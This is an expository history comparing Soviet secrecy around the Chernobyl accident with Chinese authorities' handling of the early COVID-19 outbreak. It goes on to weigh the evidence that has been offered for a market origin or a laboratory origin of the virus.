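A 1966 government decree split responsibility for the RBMK between two ministries, so each could blame the other. Medium Machine Building controlled the reactor's design, fuel and scientific work, while the Ministry of Energy built and ran the power stations. When Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, asked the Politburo meeting who was responsible for the 104 emergency shutdowns at Chernobyl in the previous five years, Alexander Meshkov, the first deputy minister of Medium Machine Building, replied that the station was not his. Meshkov also insisted that the reactor was safe if people followed the rules. Gorbachev replied that Meshkov's ministry had been saying so for thirty years.

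Soviet regulations required designers to list every way in which a reactor broke the safety rules, so that the regulator could decide whether to allow each violation. Shteynberg's commission found that the design of Unit 4 violated nine articles of the 1974 nuclear safety rules, most of them concerning control and emergency shutdown, but the designers had listed none. Three supervisory committees approved the safety report in 1975. The one responsible for nuclear safety was then a division of Medium Machine Building, the ministry that had developed the reactor.

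The government created a separate nuclear regulator about three years before the accident. But Boris Shcherbina, the deputy prime minister who led the official investigation, told the Politburo that the regulator inspected only the nuclear parts of a plant. Other agencies looked after the pipes and generators. He also reported that the Ministry of Energy's governing board had not discussed nuclear safety since 1983, and that RBMK staff had no training centre, although the government had ordered one in 1980. Bryukhanov, the plant's director, drew double pay for meeting his electricity quota.

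Some criticism did get into print. In 1979 Nikolai Dollezhal, the RBMK's chief designer, argued in the party journal *Kommunist* against crowding nuclear plants together near cities. The leaders of both ministries thought his warnings unfounded. According to *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986), Gorbachev later said that they had "gagged" Dollezhal.

### How far secrecy caused the accident

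Historians disagree less about these facts than about how to weigh them. Serhii Plokhy, in *Chernobyl: A History of a Nuclear Catastrophe* (2018), traces the accident to flaws in the Soviet political system that worsened those of the nuclear industry. Secrecy inherited from the weapons programme is prominent among these flaws. Sonja Schmid is more cautious. Her *Producing Power* (2015) begins with the trial of the plant's managers and critically examines the rival explanations, which the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) lists as operator error, reactor design and the deficiencies of the Soviet system. She argues that the planners had practical reasons for choosing the RBMK, and that much of the trouble came when a secretive weapons ministry handed its technology to a civilian ministry that lacked its experience. The planning papers support her on the first point.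 In 1967 Chernobyl's planners ranked the RBMK worst of three reactor types on engineering and economic grounds, but industry could supply its equipment sooner.

There is good evidence that secrecy contributed to the accident. The Chernobyl crew might well have stopped the test if they had known why the Leningrad reactor failed or how a small margin affected a scram, and Shteynberg's commission thought so too. Outsiders might also have caught the fault if they had been given the data. In August 1986, Soviet delegates gave foreign experts data on the rods and on the reactor's state before the accident, without mentioning that a scram could add reactivity. Western analysts soon worked that out, although knowing about the explosion helped them decide where to look.

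But the designers could not have disclosed how unstable the reactor could become, because they had never worked it out. They knew it could become unstable, but they had not calculated the steam effect below half power. Soviet computers were poor, and the three-dimensional models needed for this became available only shortly before the accident. Secrecy also does not explain why the plants ignored a letter they had received. An independent regulator with the power to close a reactor could have forced the designers to do the missing calculations and fix the rods, even if all the documents had stayed classified. On this evidence, secrecy was one cause of the accident, but probably a less important one than the lack of anyone outside the two ministries who could overrule them.

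### The first days

The first information Moscow received was wrong. Bryukhanov reported that the fire was out and the reactor intact. In its first official report, the Ministry of Energy said that crews were cooling the core and that health officials saw no need to evacuate Pripyat. The National Security Archive has published both accounts. Some of this was genuine confusion, since few people at the plant could believe that the core had been destroyed. But the science journalist Vladimir Gubarev, who went to the site, told the Central Committee that the radiation in Pripyat was evident within an hour. He said that local officials could do nothing without orders from Moscow and that the town had no evacuation plan.

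Shcherbina's commission arrived on the evening of 26 April. Buses began evacuating Pripyat's nearly 50,000 residents at about two o'clock the next afternoon, some 36 hours after the explosion. Until then, people had shopped and children had played outdoors. Communication was poor even within the government. The head of the state weather service said he had informed the Ukrainian authorities by 11:20 on the first morning. The party leader of Belarus, where much of the fallout landed, said his republic had heard nothing from the weather service head.

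The rest of the world found out from Sweden, where instruments picked up the radioactivity on 28 April. The CIA learned of the accident from the Swedes that day, according to *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020). The Soviet authorities announced it that evening in a few sentences, almost three days after the explosion. On 1 May the authorities in Kiev, about 100 kilometres to the south, held the usual parade, with children marching, although the wind had recently turned towards the city. The KGB's files include a graph of background radiation at Kiev's nuclear research institute for 30 April to 2 May, so people in the city were measuring it. Gorbachev did not speak publicly about the accident until 14 May. A CIA assessment reproduced in *ChernobylCIAFiles.pdf* (2014) suggests that he wanted to limit his personal responsibility and give his experts time to gain control.

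Secrecy damaged the Soviet government's credibility even when it told the truth. It announced two deaths, which was the correct number for the first day, but American intelligence analysts called the figure "preposterous".

Officials kept hiding information for years. Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist and member of the Soviet parliament, copied the secret papers of the Politburo's Chernobyl group in 1991 before anyone could remove them. The papers show that on 8 May 1986 the Health Ministry raised the permitted radiation exposure for the public tenfold, and fiftyfold in special cases. On 12 May more than 10,000 people were in hospital for examination or treatment, 345 of them with symptoms of radiation sickness. Yaroshinskaya thinks the new limits explain why so many patients soon went home, though some had probably been in hospital only for observation. Officials also recommended making sausages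 from contaminated meat mixed with ten times as much clean meat, and distributing them as widely as possible around the country.

Openness did not guarantee trust either. Swedish officials published what they knew, but many Swedes were still dissatisfied because the figures kept changing and the units were confusing.

### What central control made possible

Once Moscow understood the scale of the disaster, it could send almost any person or equipment to Chernobyl. About 600,000 people, whom the Soviets called liquidators, took part in the clean-up between 1986 and 1990. By the end of 1986 the army alone had deployed 22,500 servicemen and 6,500 vehicles and other pieces of equipment, and the air force had flown 18,818 missions. Doctors across Ukraine screened people from the contaminated districts and tested children's thyroids two or three times that year. Few governments could have moved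 so many people so quickly, and Savranskaya contrasts this with how unprepared the same system had been in April.

The liquidators suffered for some of this speed. Radiation disabled the remote-controlled machines almost at once, and soldiers replaced them. In August 1986 a KGB general complained that commanders at the site were using their men inefficiently. That October a group of sick liquidators at a sanatorium near Kharkov wrote to the Central Committee that they had no winter clothes and that no radiation specialist had examined them. Gorbachev signed a resolution calling their treatment heartless.

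### Vienna, the trial and the revision

At the Politburo meeting of 3 July, Shcherbina blamed the operators first, but he also described the steam effect and the fault in the control rods. His experts expected an international inspection to leave the RBMK "ostracized". Valery Legasov, the deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute, told the meeting that specialists had known the reactor's weak spot for fifteen years and that he was personally at fault. He added that the reactor was not a bad machine.

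Legasov, who had written the Soviet account with Armen Abagyan and other experts, presented it to the IAEA in Vienna seven weeks later. Five years after that, Abagyan led one of the Soviet reinvestigations (Abagyan, Asmolov and colleagues). The delegation was remarkably frank for the time. It spoke for hours and admitted that steam increased the reactor's power. But it left out the fault in the rods, and the written account claimed that the large number of rods made up for their slow movement. Ignorance cannot explain the omission, because Shcherbina had described the fault to the Politburo in July.

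The IAEA's advisers had little to test this account against. Their first report, INSAG-1, was an "agreed report" prepared with the Soviet experts, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). The account also suited Western nuclear companies and officials, who, as Nuclear Engineering International has pointed out, wanted to reassure the public that nothing similar could happen at home. An accident caused by reckless operators in an unusual reactor was about the most comforting explanation available.

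Soviet experts acknowledged the rod problem at another conference in Vienna in 1987. The advisers gave more weight in their 1992 revision to the design and to how the Soviet Union regulated nuclear power. They wrote that INSAG-1 would have been different if the delegates had told them about the rods.

The Soviet courts never made a similar correction. In July 1987 six men from the plant stood trial in the town of Chernobyl, mostly behind closed doors. The court sentenced Bryukhanov, Dyatlov and the chief engineer, Nikolai Fomin, to ten years in a labour camp, and the other three to between two and five years. The party had dismissed several senior officials, including Meshkov, but no designer went to prison. The authorities released Dyatlov early because of his health.

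After Vienna, Legasov became more critical and pressed for nuclear safety reforms, which colleagues resisted. In recollections that *Pravda* published after he killed himself in April 1988, he called the accident the culmination of decades of economic mismanagement. His testimony is complicated by a *Pravda* article he had signed before the accident, which held up nuclear power as a model of safety. Gorbachev reminded the Politburo of that article.

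### How many people died

Estimates run from 31 to 200,000, mostly because they count different things.

Bodanski (2004) counts 31 prompt deaths among plant workers and emergency crews. Two men died within hours of the explosion, 28 more people died of acute radiation sickness in 1986, and the other died of a blood clot in the heart. Doctors identified each of these people, so the count is about as reliable as such counts can be.

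Thyroid cancer is the clearest later effect of the accident. Children drank milk that contained radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. As late as January 1992, a leading Russian scientist, Evgeny Velikhov, told visiting members of the US Congress that Soviet records showed no increase in cancer. Cancer registries recorded more than 19,000 thyroid cancers up to 2015 among people in Belarus, Ukraine and the worst-affected parts of Russia who were under 18 when the accident happened. UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee on radiation, attributes about a quarter of them, roughly 5,000, to the fallout. Many of the rest are due to better screening and to the group growing older. Surgeons can usually cure the disease, and only 15 patients had died by 2005.

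For other cancers, researchers have to calculate. They usually assume that risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose, and that each sievert (the unit of radiation dose) adds about five percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer. If 1,000 people receive a tenth of a sievert each, the expected number of additional deaths is

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5.

Perhaps 200 of the same people would die of cancer anyway, so Yaroshinskaya is badly wrong to say that 100 rem (one sievert) guarantees cancer.

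The projections differ mainly in how many people they include. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three most affected governments, considered the most heavily exposed people. The World Health Organization (WHO) added residents of less contaminated areas in 2006. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues (2006) covered all of Europe, and Bodanski's projection is larger still. Greenpeace, the environmental group, instead compared death rates.

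| Estimated deaths | Population | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (Chernobyl Forum) | About 600,000 liquidators, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas | Projection from doses |
| 9,000 (WHO) | The same people and several million others in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine | Projection from doses |
| 16,000 by 2065 (Cardis and colleagues) | Europe | Projection from doses, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000 |
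| 30,000 (Bodanski) | Everyone exposed | Projection from doses |
| 200,000 between 1990 and 2004 (Greenpeace) | Belarus, Russia and Ukraine | Comparison of death rates |

The estimate of 30,000 deaths depends heavily on tiny doses. UNSCEAR once put the total dose to everyone at about 600,000 person-sieverts, and multiplying that by 0.05 deaths per person-sievert gives 30,000. Most of these hypothetical victims received less radiation from Chernobyl than they get from natural sources in a few years. It is uncertain whether such doses kill anyone, and no survey could settle the question. Even the Forum's 4,000 deaths would raise cancer mortality in the most exposed group by only about 3 percent.

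Greenpeace's estimate avoids the assumption about small doses but has a worse problem, because a comparison between regions can easily include deaths that radiation didn't cause. Death rates rose sharply across the former Soviet Union in the 1990s, including in places the fallout never reached, as incomes collapsed and people drank more.

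## How Chinese authorities handled the outbreak and the search for its origin

Soviet officials hid information about the Chernobyl accident for years, but investigators eventually largely worked out its cause. Chinese officials have withheld evidence about the pandemic, and its origin is still unknown. Their conduct can be judged whether or not the virus came from a laboratory.

Two investigations cover the first weeks in detail. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), a review prepared for the WHO, draws on interviews, published studies and internal correspondence. *China Confronts COVID-19* (Kang, 2021) collects a series of Associated Press reports from 2020, based on leaked Chinese documents and recordings of internal WHO meetings. Many of the reporters' sources were anonymous, but two other people confirmed the contents of the most important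 memo.

### From the first patients to the lockdown

The earliest known patients fell ill in the first days of December 2019. On 24 December, doctors in Wuhan sent a sample from a patient with unexplained pneumonia to Vision Medicals, a commercial laboratory. By 27 December the laboratory had assembled most of the genome of a new coronavirus that resembled the SARS virus, and it told Wuhan officials.

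On 30 December Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about the pneumonia, and both leaked. A Chinese business site reported one of them the next morning, and health officials in Taiwan saw the news and wrote to the WHO. The WHO's monitoring system picked up a translation of the report, and that afternoon its China office noticed a public bulletin from Wuhan describing 27 cases. Within a day, officials closed the Huanan Seafood Market, where many of the patients had been. On 3 January, two days after the WHO asked for details, China reported 44 cases and no deaths.

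Meanwhile, the police were punishing people who talked about the outbreak. On 2 January national television reported that eight doctors had been punished for spreading rumours. Dali Yang, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, told the Associated Press that this intimidated the whole profession. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, had warned former classmates in a private chat group on 30 December about a SARS-like illness at his hospital. On 3 January the police made him sign a reprimand for spreading false information. He later caught the virus and died on 7 February. The police withdrew the reprimand after an outcry and an official inquiry.

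Also on 3 January, the National Health Commission, China's top health authority, sent laboratories a confidential order to destroy their samples of the virus or hand them to designated institutes, and to publish nothing about it without permission. The order stopped the Wuhan Institute of Virology from releasing the genome, which its scientists had decoded the day before. The commission later said it wanted to keep laboratories safe and have four of them check the result. Chinese law does require approval for experiments on dangerous new viruses. But some of Kang's sources said researchers at the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (the Chinese CDC) wanted to publish first, in an agency that promoted people for papers in prestigious journals.

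By 5 January three government laboratories and Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai had the full genome. Zhang's team told the commission that the virus probably spread through the air and recommended precautions in public places, but the government still released nothing. On 8 January doctors in Thailand found a sick traveller from Wuhan and decoded part of her virus, but they had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. Zhang's team published the genome on 11 January without permission. The government laboratories released theirs the next day, and health authorities temporarily closed Zhang's laboratory.

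Thailand's case became public on 13 January and alarmed officials in Beijing. The next day Ma Xiaowei, the head of the health commission, told provincial officials in a closed teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS. According to the leaked memo, he also told them to prepare for a pandemic and said that the virus could possibly spread between people. On 15 January the Chinese CDC moved to its highest emergency level, and Li Qun, the head of its emergency centre, said on state television that the risk of sustained spread between people was low.

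Wuhan held a banquet for tens of thousands of people that week, and millions began travelling for the Lunar New Year. On 20 January President Xi Jinping spoke publicly about the virus for the first time, and the epidemiologist Zhong Nanshan announced that it spread from person to person. The Associated Press estimated that more than 3,000 people had caught it during the week officials stayed silent. The government locked down Wuhan on 23 January. The main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response gives 830 known cases and 25 deaths at that point, while its companion volume, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), gives 581 cases and 17 deaths.

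### Local officials, Beijing and what they knew

Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said in late January that he could disclose information only with authorisation. He had an obvious motive for blaming Beijing, but Beijing did issue the order of 3 January and was responsible for the six days of silence. Wuhan officials also took part in the concealment by making hospital staff clear reports with supervisors and obstructing doctors who tried to report that patients were infecting one another. From 5 January the national bulletins recorded no new cases for almost two weeks, while the province's politicians were holding their main annual meetings in the city.

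The Associated Press could not determine whether Wuhan had failed to report those cases or Beijing had failed to record them. One episode suggests the failure was in Beijing. On 12 January a team in Shenzhen, hundreds of miles from Wuhan, confirmed the virus in six members of one family. The team's leader, Yuen Kwok-yung, said he told the CDC at every level, yet his cases did not appear in the national bulletins either. The rules for confirming a case were also strict, requiring doctors to send samples to Beijing for sequencing even after a positive test.

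Officials in Beijing may have been sincerely uncertain about the virus in the first half of January, partly because other officials had suppressed the evidence. Chinese scientists had wrongly blamed SARS on chlamydia in 2003, so they had reason to check their results this time. Two teams of experts went to Wuhan in early January and found no clear sign of spread between people. But they looked for severe pneumonia in people who had visited the market, so they were likely to miss the patients who would have shown that the virus was spreading elsewhere. More than half a dozen doctors and nurses fell ill during the second team's visit. Because the official figures showed no new cases, some Chinese CDC researchers also came to believe that the virus did not spread easily.

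That excuse is weaker after 14 January. Ray Yip, who used to run the American CDC's office in China, defended the delay because the government was already acting in private, handing out test kits and ordering hospitals to open fever clinics. Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist in Hong Kong, pointed out that a false alarm would have damaged officials' credibility. These are fair reasons for delaying an announcement by a few days, but they do not justify telling the public that the risk was low while telling provincial officials to prepare for a pandemic.

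The government tended to disclose information only after it had come out by other means. Wuhan issued its bulletin after its notices had leaked, state media announced the new virus after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, and the government laboratories published the genome after Zhang had. The Chinese CDC needed permission to issue public warnings, and the laboratories needed permission to publish. Outsiders learned of the danger mainly when someone got around these central controls.

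In January 2021 the Panel concluded that both local and national Chinese authorities could have applied public health measures more forcefully, as ABC 17 News' *China and WHO acted too slowly to contain Covid-19, says independent panel* reported. The Panel also criticised the WHO for not advising countries to assume that the virus spread between people. WHO officials praised China in public while complaining in private. Michael Ryan, the emergencies chief, said in one recorded meeting that this would not have happened in Congo, apparently referring to its recent Ebola outbreak. The officials had little power to demand more and feared losing the access they had.

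Openness did not guarantee action either. Most governments did little for weeks after the WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, and the Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month". The world had lost part of January to Chinese secrecy, but that secrecy cannot explain why governments failed to act after the warning.

### What earlier action might have prevented

In *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Nature, 2020), Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of the delay. They used an SEIR model, which sorts people into four groups: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, and removed (recovered, dead or isolated). They used anonymised data on people's movements to link the outbreaks in Chinese cities, then simulated the epidemic with the government's measures, without them, and with them starting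 earlier.

Lai and colleagues estimated that mainland China had about 114,000 cases by 29 February 2020, with an interquartile range of 77,000 to 165,000, and that it would have had about 67 times as many without control measures. The dates below are counted back from the lockdown on 23 January, and the case numbers are calculated by applying the model's percentage reductions to the central estimate of 114,000.

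| Measures begin | Reduction in cases | Cases by 29 February | What officials had by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January | None | 114,000 | Public confirmation of spread between people |
| 16 January | 66% | 39,000 | A private order to prepare for a pandemic |
| 9 January | 86% | 16,000 | Several complete genomes, but no test distributed in Wuhan |
| 2 January | 95% | 6,000 | One nearly complete genome and a few dozen known patients |

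The reductions are so large because the epidemic was growing exponentially. If starting a week earlier leaves 34 percent of the cases, each week of delay multiplies them by 1 / 0.34, or about 2.9, which is a doubling every four and a half days. At that rate, the six days between the teleconference and Xi's announcement multiplied the eventual number of cases by about 2.5, so introducing the full set of measures six days earlier would have prevented roughly 60 percent of them.

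But a public warning on 14 January would not have put the full set of measures in place. The model shifts the timing of them all together, including finding and isolating cases, restricting travel and keeping people apart. In the model, finding and isolating cases prevented more infections than the other two measures, but it depended on a test. The Chinese CDC did not distribute one in Wuhan until 11 January, so nobody could have done what the estimate for 2 January assumes. A referee in Nature's published *Peer Review File* (2020) accurately called the exercise a what-if analysis.

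The official case counts used in the model are also least reliable for early January, when the bulletins recorded almost nothing. The result covers only mainland China, and an infected traveller had reached Thailand by 8 January, so even much faster action might not have prevented a pandemic. The 16 January estimate is the most useful, because by then the leadership knew enough to act and had already begun acting in secret.

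Central control was more useful once the government had decided to use it publicly. In February 2020, a joint mission of WHO and Chinese experts judged that the lockdown and related measures had quickly reduced transmission. As at Chernobyl, the state could mobilise people and resources on a huge scale after a bad start. But the Panel also counts two democracies, New Zealand and South Korea, alongside China among the countries that aggressively contained the virus.

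### The evidence investigators requested

China and the WHO agreed the terms of a joint study in July 2020, but the international team did not begin work in Wuhan until January 2021. The 17 foreign and 17 Chinese experts spent 28 days on the study and rated a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely" without physically inspecting the laboratories. According to WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), staff at the Wuhan Institute of Virology assured the team that they followed proper procedures.

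This later assessment comes from SAGO, an expert group the WHO set up in 2021 to study the origins of new pathogens. Its members concluded that an animal origin had the best scientific support, but they could not rule out a laboratory incident.

Chinese scientists carried out some of the studies that the joint team recommended. They tested 43,850 samples from Wuhan blood donors and reported no antibodies to the virus from before the outbreak. They also reviewed about 76,000 medical records for missed cases. SAGO's members found that the reviewers used a strict definition of the illness and would have missed milder cases, which limited how informative the review was.

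Research on the animal trade was much more limited. After SARS reappeared in late 2003, Chinese investigators visited farms in 12 provinces that had supplied civets, a possible carrier, to a market in Guangdong. They took 1,107 samples and published the results. SAGO has received no comparable study of the farms that supplied the Huanan market, nor precise information about which animals the market sold and where they came from.

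The Chinese CDC collected environmental samples from the market in January 2020 but released important genetic data from them only in 2023, as a paper by its scientists neared publication. SAGO learned of the data after foreign researchers had analysed them. The data contained traces of animals that can carry the virus, so China had held back the evidence most relevant to the theory of an animal origin for about three years.

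The WHO also asked the operators of a Chinese database for 508 genetic sequences of the virus from patients who fell ill in January and February 2020. Researchers had already uploaded the sequences, but the operators did not release them.

The WHO also asked China for safety records, audits and staff health records from the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the Wuhan CDC laboratory, and for interviews with their employees. The government refused and proposed investigating laboratories in other countries instead. WHO (2025) confirmed in June that China had still not shared the sequences, the detailed market information or the laboratory records. In a separate dispute about intelligence, the WHO had also failed to obtain the material behind American and German government reports.

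### China's answer

In April 2025, the State Council Information Office of China published the government's fullest reply, the white paper *Covid-19 Prevention, Control and Origins Tracing*. It maintains that China shared information promptly and without reservation, and that no later findings contradict the joint study. From this it concludes that the search for the origin within China "has ended". China's National Health Commission (2025) said the next phase of the search should take place mainly in the United States.

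Part of the defence is sound. Chinese scientists identified the virus and sequenced its genome remarkably fast, and WHO officials admired this work even while complaining about secrecy. China also let in several international missions. According to the white paper, members of these missions said they could visit every place and see every file they had planned to.

The account of the first weeks is less convincing. It says China identified the virus on 8 January, though government laboratories had decoded its full genome by 5 January. It also says China gave the WHO the genome on 12 January, but omits that Zhang had published it the day before.

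The claim that the search is finished has even weaker support. The joint study itself recommended more work on animals, farms and early patients in China, and SAGO lists much of this work as not done or not published. The white paper includes a laboratory audit in the follow-up research, but SAGO has received no audit files. The white paper suggests that frozen food may have carried the virus into Wuhan from abroad. The joint study rated this as possible but infection through an animal as more likely, and SAGO has found no new evidence for the frozen-food route since 2022.

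The health commission cited 106 American blood donations from December 2019 and January 2020 that tested positive for antibodies to the virus as support for a search in the United States. No other laboratory had confirmed the result when SAGO reviewed it. The commission also said the government had issued the white paper because a federal court in Missouri had awarded the state $24.49 billion in a judgment against China and the White House had published a web page blaming China for the virus.

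### Why the refusals do not reveal the origin

It is tempting to treat the refusals as a confession. An institute with nothing to hide, the argument goes, would open its records. The refusals could tell us something, but only to the extent that officials would be likelier to refuse if a laboratory had caused the pandemic than if an animal had. In the usual terms of probability,

new odds of a laboratory origin = old odds × (chance of refusal if it was a laboratory / chance of refusal if it was an animal).

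Officials' refusal to cooperate is weak evidence of a laboratory origin if they would probably have refused after an animal infection too. To use invented numbers, suppose someone starts with even odds and thinks officials would refuse 90 percent of the time after a laboratory accident and 75 percent of the time after an animal infection. Refusal is then 1.2 times as likely after a laboratory accident, which raises the probability of a laboratory origin from 50 percent to about 55 percent. A larger increase would require a reason to think that officials would have been open about an animal origin, and there is little sign of that.

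Chinese authorities had motives to hide either a laboratory accident or a market origin. A laboratory accident would have disgraced a state institute and the ministry above it. Chinese law prohibits the wildlife trade in markets like Huanan, according to the WHO assessment, so full records from the market might show that officials had tolerated an illegal business after SARS had shown the danger. The laboratory's files could also reveal safety lapses unrelated to COVID-19. Lawsuits give the government another reason to keep documents from foreigners, whatever the documents contain.

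Chinese officials may not know how the outbreak began. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2021 that China behaved as it did partly because it was uncertain where an investigation might lead and resented foreign pressure. A government in that position has reason to refuse every request, because it cannot tell which files would embarrass it.

Chinese officials concealed the SARS outbreak for months even though that virus came from animals, so concealment alone does not show that a virus came from a laboratory. In January 2020, Ryan told his WHO colleagues that they were in "exactly the same scenario" again, endlessly asking China for updates.

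The missing records also limit what anyone can infer from a lack of evidence. SAGO has seen no evidence of an accident at a Wuhan laboratory, but its members have not been allowed to examine the records most likely to contain it. The negative tests on animals from the market are nearly as hard to interpret, because investigators sampled few of the susceptible species and traders had probably removed many of the animals before sampling began.

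## Market or laboratory: the evidence on the origin of COVID-19

Scientists don't have the laboratory's files or the farms' records, so they have had to argue from public evidence. To make the case for the market, they have studied where the first known patients lived, how early copies of the virus differed, and the swabs investigators took from the stalls. The case for a laboratory origin depends mostly on what the Wuhan Institute of Virology (WIV) studied and what its scientists had hoped to do.

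### What may have happened

"Market" and "laboratory" each cover more than one possibility. An animal may have infected a trader at the Huanan market, or a farmer somewhere else who then carried the virus to Wuhan. A research accident, in the field or in the laboratory, may have involved a natural virus or one that scientists had altered. So a person can doubt that the virus first infected people at the market without suspecting a research accident, or suspect an accident without believing that anyone altered the virus.

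The virus's genome can help show whether scientists altered it, but it is little help in determining whether it escaped from a laboratory, because a natural virus looks the same whether somebody caught it at a market stall or at a laboratory bench. People who think scientists altered the virus point to a feature that helps it infect human cells and that its known close relatives lack. SAGO, in its assessment for the WHO, says that more distantly related coronaviruses in nature have similar features, and that nothing in the genome favours deliberate alteration over ordinary evolution. It also says that the biological data do not refute alteration.

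### Where the first known patients lived

Worobey, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *The Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market in Wuhan was the early epicenter*, mapped the homes of people who fell ill in December 2019. The joint study by the WHO and China had identified 174 such patients, and Worobey's team read the locations of 155 from maps in the study's report. Only 35 of the 155 had a known link to the market. Half of the other 120 lived within 4 kilometres of it, while the median distance for the city's population was 16 kilometres. If the outbreak had begun elsewhere, the homes of these 120 should have been scattered across Wuhan much like those of other people their age.

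The team also checked whether the market was simply a busy place where any new virus would surface. Social media check-ins from 2013 and 2014 suggest that at least 70 other markets in Wuhan had more visitors, as did 430 other sites where a respiratory virus might spread easily. Only four markets in the city regularly sold live wild mammals, and it would be quite a coincidence for the first noticed cluster to appear at one of them if the virus had come from elsewhere.

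The main criticism is that investigators may have been more likely to find patients who lived near the market. In *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable* (2026), the physicist Michael Weissman, who thinks a laboratory origin much more probable than an animal one, quotes the joint study's chronology. On 30 December officials searched for pneumonia patients who had been exposed to the market, and the next day they continued at hospitals near it and in the surrounding neighbourhood. As an invented example, suppose 200 people with no link to the market are ill, 40 of them living near it and 160 further away. If investigators find half of those nearby but only one in twenty of the others, they record 20 patients near the market and 8 elsewhere. The recorded patients then seem to cluster around the market, although most of the people who were ill lived further away.

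Worobey and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They could delete the 81 unlinked patients who lived nearest the market, two thirds of the total, before the remaining distances stopped being statistically significant. They also argued that all the patients had been in hospital, so few if any could have been found by searching the neighbourhood. The later paper on animal traces, *Genetic tracing of market wildlife and viruses at the epicenter*, correctly adds that the case definition did not mention where anyone lived, but investigators can look harder in one district without writing it into a definition. Evidence that did not depend on the search gives better support. Several hospitals diagnosed the first patients independently, before anyone had noticed the connection with the market. Deaths from pneumonia rose first in the districts around it, and later blood tests found the most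 past infections there.

The two sides also disagree about why the unlinked patients lived closer to the market than the linked ones, at a median of 4.0 kilometres against 5.7. Worobey's team thinks the linked patients were mostly workers who commuted, while the unlinked ones caught the virus in the neighbourhood where they lived. Weissman thinks biased searching produced the difference, because patients with a link could be recorded wherever they lived, while patients without one were more likely to be recorded if they lived nearby.

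In a 2024 reply, Florence Débarre and Worobey simulated an outbreak in which a few infected people cause most new infections. They showed that the unlinked patients could, by chance, end up living as close to the market as the linked ones. Weissman reran their code with the difference in distance that Worobey's team had observed, and found it improbable unless the virus had moved in very short steps among the unlinked patients. Débarre and Worobey had suggested that market workers could have infected people just outside the market and that the virus then circulated locally. Weissman answers that if the virus circulated so locally in that neighbourhood, a tight cluster could have formed there however it arrived.

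Weissman thinks the addresses give little evidence for or against the market as the starting point, and he seems to be right. Everyone agrees that the virus spread there early. Markets have been the centre of other outbreaks without being their origin, as in Beijing, where the virus reappeared at the Xinfadi wholesale market after 56 days with no detected local transmission. SAGO likewise concluded that Huanan was important in the early spread, but that the addresses cannot show whether an infected animal or an infected person brought the virus in.

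### One introduction or two

In *The molecular epidemiology of multiple zoonotic origins of SARS-CoV-2*, Pekar, Magee and colleagues (2022) used the virus's family tree to investigate its origin, comparing 787 genomes from samples taken by 14 February 2020. These fell into two lineages, A and B, which differ by two mutations. Either one lineage evolved into the other in people, or the two reached people separately. Separate introductions would be easy to explain at a market full of infected animals, whereas a laboratory origin would require two accidents, or one that released both lineages.

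The team simulated epidemics that each began with one infected person and counted how often the virus's family tree had two large branches like the real ones. In the published results, this happened in fewer than one run in a hundred. The Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds, was about 60 in favour of two introductions. They estimated that lineage B first infected someone around 18 November 2019 (range 23 October to 8 December) and that lineage A followed within days or weeks.

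*Purported quantitative support for multiple introductions of SARS-CoV-2 into humans* (McCowan, 2025) describes three mistakes in the calculation, which other people found when they tried to reproduce it. An error in the code undercounted the trees that a single introduction could produce. Another mistake inflated the figure for two introductions, and a third counted some of those outcomes twice. Pekar's team published a correction that lowered the factor from 60 to about 4.

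McCowan then found a more basic problem. The team counted a simulated tree from a single introduction as a match only if each branch held at least 30 percent of the samples and at least two mutations separated the branches. It applied neither condition to trees from two introductions. When McCowan applied the 30 percent condition to both hypotheses, using 110,000 successful simulated epidemics, the chance of a match from two introductions fell from 22.6 percent to 2.5 percent, which reversed the result. The last column below shows what each version would mean for someone who initially thought one introduction and two were equally likely.

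| Version of the calculation | Bayes factor for two introductions | Probability of two introductions |
|---|---|---|
| Pekar and colleagues, as first published | 60 | 98% |
| Pekar and colleagues, corrected | 4.3 | 81% |
| McCowan, same size condition for both | 0.5 | 33% |
| McCowan, all conditions for both | At most 0.25 | At most 20% |

The lowest figure depends on the assumption that the virus mutated at the same rate in animals as in people. The objection about unequal conditions doesn't need that assumption, and it is persuasive. Weissman's *Bayesian Re-Analysis of the Phylogenetic Topology of Early SARS-CoV-2 Case Sequences* (2025) also finds a single introduction more likely. However, SAGO counts two introductions among its evidence, and cites newer analyses from 2025, some by Pekar's team, that still find a single introduction highly unlikely.

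The correction also matters because two introductions would remove a difficulty for the market hypothesis. Scientists could classify the virus from eleven patients linked to the market, and all eleven had lineage B, but lineage A is slightly closer to the related viruses in bats. If there was only one introduction and A came first, the known market patients were not at the start of the chain of infection. It is uncertain which lineage came first. One of Pekar's methods gave B an 81 percent chance of being the ancestor, while another, which took related animal viruses into account, gave A 77 percent. Investigators also found lineage A on a discarded glove in the market, and the two earliest known patients with lineage A had lived or stayed near the market.

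One infected animal is enough to start a pandemic, so a single introduction is not evidence for a laboratory origin. A somewhat earlier first patient would not rule out the market either. Weissman cites a newspaper report of Chinese government records that put the first case on 17 November, three weeks before the earliest case in the joint study. He thinks the report is probably correct. That date is compatible with the range Pekar's team gave for the first infection.

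### Animal traces in the market samples

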